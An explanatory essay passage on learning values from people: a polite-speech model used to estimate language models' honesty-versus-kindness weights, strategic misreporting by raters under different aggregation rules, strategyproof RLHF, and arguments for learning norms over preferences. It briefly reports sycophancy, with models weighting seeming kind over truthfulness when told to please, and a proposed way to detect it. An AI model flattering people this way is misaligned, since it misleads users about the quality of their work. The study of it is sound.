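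### What does "not amazing" mean?

The host may ask the guest what they thought of the cake. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, use a model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues published in 2020. It extends the rational speech act model with social aims. For a speaker who thinks the cake deserves s stars and says u, the utility is

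$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}} \log P(s \mid u) \;+\; \omega_{\text{soc}}\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s) \mid u\big] \;+\; \omega_{\text{pre}} \log P(\phi \mid u)$$

The probabilities describe what the listener will conclude. The informational term rewards words that lead the listener to the truth. The social term rewards words that make the listener believe the cake is good, where V(s) is the number of stars. The presentational term concerns the speaker's reputation, and φ is the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty.

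A simplified case shows why politeness makes people vague. Suppose the cake deserves one star out of five and the listener, who takes words literally, begins with no idea. "Terrible" fits one star only. "Not amazing" fits anything from one to four, so the listener expects 2.5 on average. A speaker who gives honesty a weight of φ and kindness the rest values the two phrases at

$$\text{terrible: } (1-\phi)\times 1 \qquad\qquad \text{not amazing: } \phi \ln\tfrac14 + (1-\phi)\times 2.5$$

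"Not amazing" is the best choice when φ is below about 0.52. "Amazing" would please the host more, but it would lead the listener to give the truth zero probability. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so anyone who gives honesty any weight avoids saying "amazing". In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, people who tried to be both kind and informative did use more indirect phrases like "not amazing" for bad work. A machine that took the words at face value would overrate the cake.

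Murthy and colleagues gave the same kind of scene to language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini, which newer models have since replaced. Each model chose among eight phrases, and the researchers looked for the weights that best explained its choices, which is in effect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with a language model as the subject.

Versions that reasoned before answering projected more honesty, with φ about 0.2 higher. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected directions, and by more than they shift people's. In people, φ was 0.49 when they were trying to be informative and 0.37 when they were trying to be kind.

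The researchers also expected a sycophantic system to put a lot of weight on seeming kind, but little on telling the truth or making the listener think well of their own work. All three model families showed this pattern when told to make someone feel good instead of informing them. Since the models were following an instruction, it is unclear whether the method would detect sycophancy that nobody asked for. The researchers suggest testing it on models trained to be sycophantic.

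Murthy and colleagues then tracked two small open models through training on preference data. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or training method. So it would be risky to treat a finished model's weights as a record of what its raters wanted. The weights also describe choices among eight phrases under one theory of politeness, and Murthy and colleagues accept that other goals might describe language models better.

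### Three raters, one setting

People influence each other more directly when a single system has to serve all of them.

Suppose three raters decide how blunt a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 2, 5 and 8, and each prefers a result closer to their own number.

| Reports | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 (all honest) | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 5, 10 | 5.67 | 5 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 5 | 5 |

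If the developer uses the average, the rater who wants 8 can report 10 and move the result to 5.67. If the rater who wants 2 expects this and reports 0, the average goes back to 5. Nobody has gained anything, but a machine that treats the reports as sincere will infer that two of its three raters hold extreme views.

With the median, the rater who wants 8 can change the result only by reporting less than 5, which moves it further from 8. A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do, and the median is strategyproof here.

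The median ignores how far away the outvoted people are. If two raters want 0 and one wants 9, the median is 0 and the average is 3. The total distance from what people want is 9 with the median and 12 with the average, so the median looks better. But if being twice as far away is four times as bad, the totals are 81 with the median and 54 with the average, so the average looks better.

The median also needs a scale on which closer is always better. Three chatbots with unrelated strengths and weaknesses have no middle one.

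### Demonstrations as votes

Fickinger and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend the assistance game to several people. The machine tries to serve all of them, for example by maximising the sum of their rewards, while each person cares about their own. The person and the machine therefore no longer share one reward, as they do in the two-player game. If V measures how good some behaviour is for person h, that person wants to maximise

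$$U_h = \alpha\, V(\text{own demonstration}) + (1-\alpha)\, V(\text{what the machine does later})$$

A small α means that the machine will act for a long time on the basis of a short demonstration.

Suppose three flatmates want the heating at 2, 5 and 8. Each sets it for one evening, and from then on a machine uses the average. The flatmate who wants 8 can set it to 10. The heating is then 2 too high for them that evening, but 0.67 closer to what they want on every evening the machine runs it. They gain overall if the machine runs the heating for more than three evenings, that is, if α is below 1/4.

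The person in the office-supplies game and the flatmate make the same kind of sacrifice, but the person in the game does so to inform the machine and the flatmate does so to mislead it.

Fickinger and colleagues show that, for sufficiently small α, only two kinds of deterministic method give everybody a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. Either one person decides, or the machine has only two possible behaviours to choose from. A person who decides alone has no need to anticipate anyone else's choices, and a voter with two options can only hurt themselves by choosing the worse one. Random methods help little, because they have to be mixtures of equally restricted methods. The proofs adapt theorems about voting that Allan Gibbard published in the 1970s.

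They also attacked maximum-entropy IRL, in a version that pools two people's demonstrations. Their program imitated a person who aims for

$$2 \times (\text{the features they want}) - (\text{the features of the other person's route})$$

so that the average of the two demonstrations comes out right. On a small grid, this person did best with an honest route when the other person's wishes were similar. When the other person cared about something else entirely, the program found a misleading route that did better.

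Someone who fakes a demonstration gives something up by doing so, unlike someone who enters a false rating on a screen. In a bandit version of the game, where people earn the reward of each arm they pull, the researchers find that this loss reduces the number of situations in which somebody can gain by misleading the machine.

### The price of honest ratings

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who answer comparisons to steer the finished system their way. In the worst case, one such rater can ruin the result of an existing method designed to maximise average welfare. In the paper's example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else gains a large influence on what the system does by falsely claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

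Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, even with unlimited data. With ten raters, it could therefore achieve 10% or less of the best possible average.

The figure comes from the same restrictions that Gibbard's theorem imposes. Suppose one of ten raters is a dictator, meaning that rater alone decides the outcome. The dictator values option A at 1 and option B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The dictator picks A, for an average value of 0.1, when B would have given almost 1. Limiting the system to two options avoids a dictator, but both options may be bad for everybody.

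The researchers' own method estimates each rater's reward function separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median of each weight across raters. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result within those margins. The method is only approximately strategyproof, but the possible gain from lying shrinks as each rater answers more questions.

This result depends on the assumption that the system can set every feature independently. That may be reasonable for length and vocabulary, but it is harder to believe for honesty and flattery, because a chatbot can't always be honest about a bad cake and also please the person who baked it.

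The method may also need a lot of data. With d features, k raters and n comparisons from each, the guaranteed shortfall from the best policy grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} \;+\; k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

if constants, logarithms and differences in how well the data cover the possible policies are left out. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. The two are equal when n = k³, which for 100 raters means a million comparisons each. This is an upper limit on the shortfall, so the method could do well with far less.

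None of this shows how often real raters try to steer the outcome. A contractor who will never use the chatbot, and whose answers are pooled with thousands of others, has little reason to try. The risk seems greater when a developer asks the public how a chatbot should handle a political dispute, because the people who answer may care a lot about the result.

### Should machines learn norms instead?

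Averages, medians and dictatorships all combine individual preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and their co-authors argue that preferences are the wrong target. In their view, a system should follow the norms that suit its role, and people's preferences are data about those norms. For example, a self-driving car should keep to the rules of the road, and a good assistant should respect its user's values without harming other people.

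One example is asking people whether they would enjoy a language model that can produce copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, and the average of their answers would be some evidence of how much they would enjoy it. It wouldn't show whether the system ought to produce the stories, which also depends on the copyright owners.

On this account, existing feedback methods already learn norms to some extent. When raters judge how harmless or truthful an answer is, they aren't reporting what they would like to read. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers misdescribe these methods as capturing people's preferences.

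They propose that when people disagree, those affected should negotiate standards for each kind of system, instead of one system maximising everybody's combined preferences. One objection is that no agreement will emerge. They reply that a system could follow the norms people *would* agree to, and that people can use separate systems when their choices hardly affect others. They also expect norms to be easier to agree on than a scale for comparing everyone's preferences.

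The last reply is plausible, but a defender of preference learning can object to its appeal to hypothetical agreement. To predict what people would agree to, a machine needs information about what they want and what they would give up for it. Negotiation also leaves people with a motive to exaggerate, because Gibbard's result applies to any procedure that turns people's choices into one of several outcomes, including a vote on norms.

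Hadfield (2025) argues in the talk *Alignment is social* that what people approve of depends on the institutions around them, from courts to conversations about who left the milk out. A robot rewarded for each box it carries will knock over a vase that appears in its path, but a person paid by the box will walk around it because they can imagine what their employer and neighbours would say.

She wants machines to have the same general ability to enter an unfamiliar group and work out what it accepts, especially by watching what people punish. Some of the rules, perhaps including one about finishing your cake, will be what she calls silly rules. Their content is arbitrary and they don't directly affect anyone's welfare, but they help keep the group's system of norms going. When she gave the talk, her research group was still testing whether artificial agents that pay special attention to punishment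 learn such rules better.

An audience member asked whether RLHF could extract the model of these norms that each person already carries. Hadfield agreed that people carry such a model, but said that the norms keep changing, as they did with masks during the COVID pandemic. A system trained on last year's judgements therefore has to keep observing people.

A defender can accept this and still conclude that the machine should keep learning from people. The model can also include norms as another unknown, alongside taste and concern for others. If the guest accepts cake in every house they visit but never buys any, a rule or a wish to please explains this better than a sweet tooth does. A kitchen robot also can't work out from norms alone whether to make soup or salad, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that an assistant still has to learn what each user prefers.

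They also warn that some norms are oppressive. To recognise one, it helps to know what people would choose without it, which is again a question about preferences.

The defender's reply is weaker on what the machine should do with its conclusions. Suppose it has inferred that the guest dislikes cake, is fond of the host and was brought up to clear their plate. It should probably leave cake off the guest's shopping list, but if it is helping the guest at the party, it should probably not announce that they dislike the cake. The machine can infer all three facts from the guest's behaviour, but somebody still has to decide which of them matters for the task at hand.
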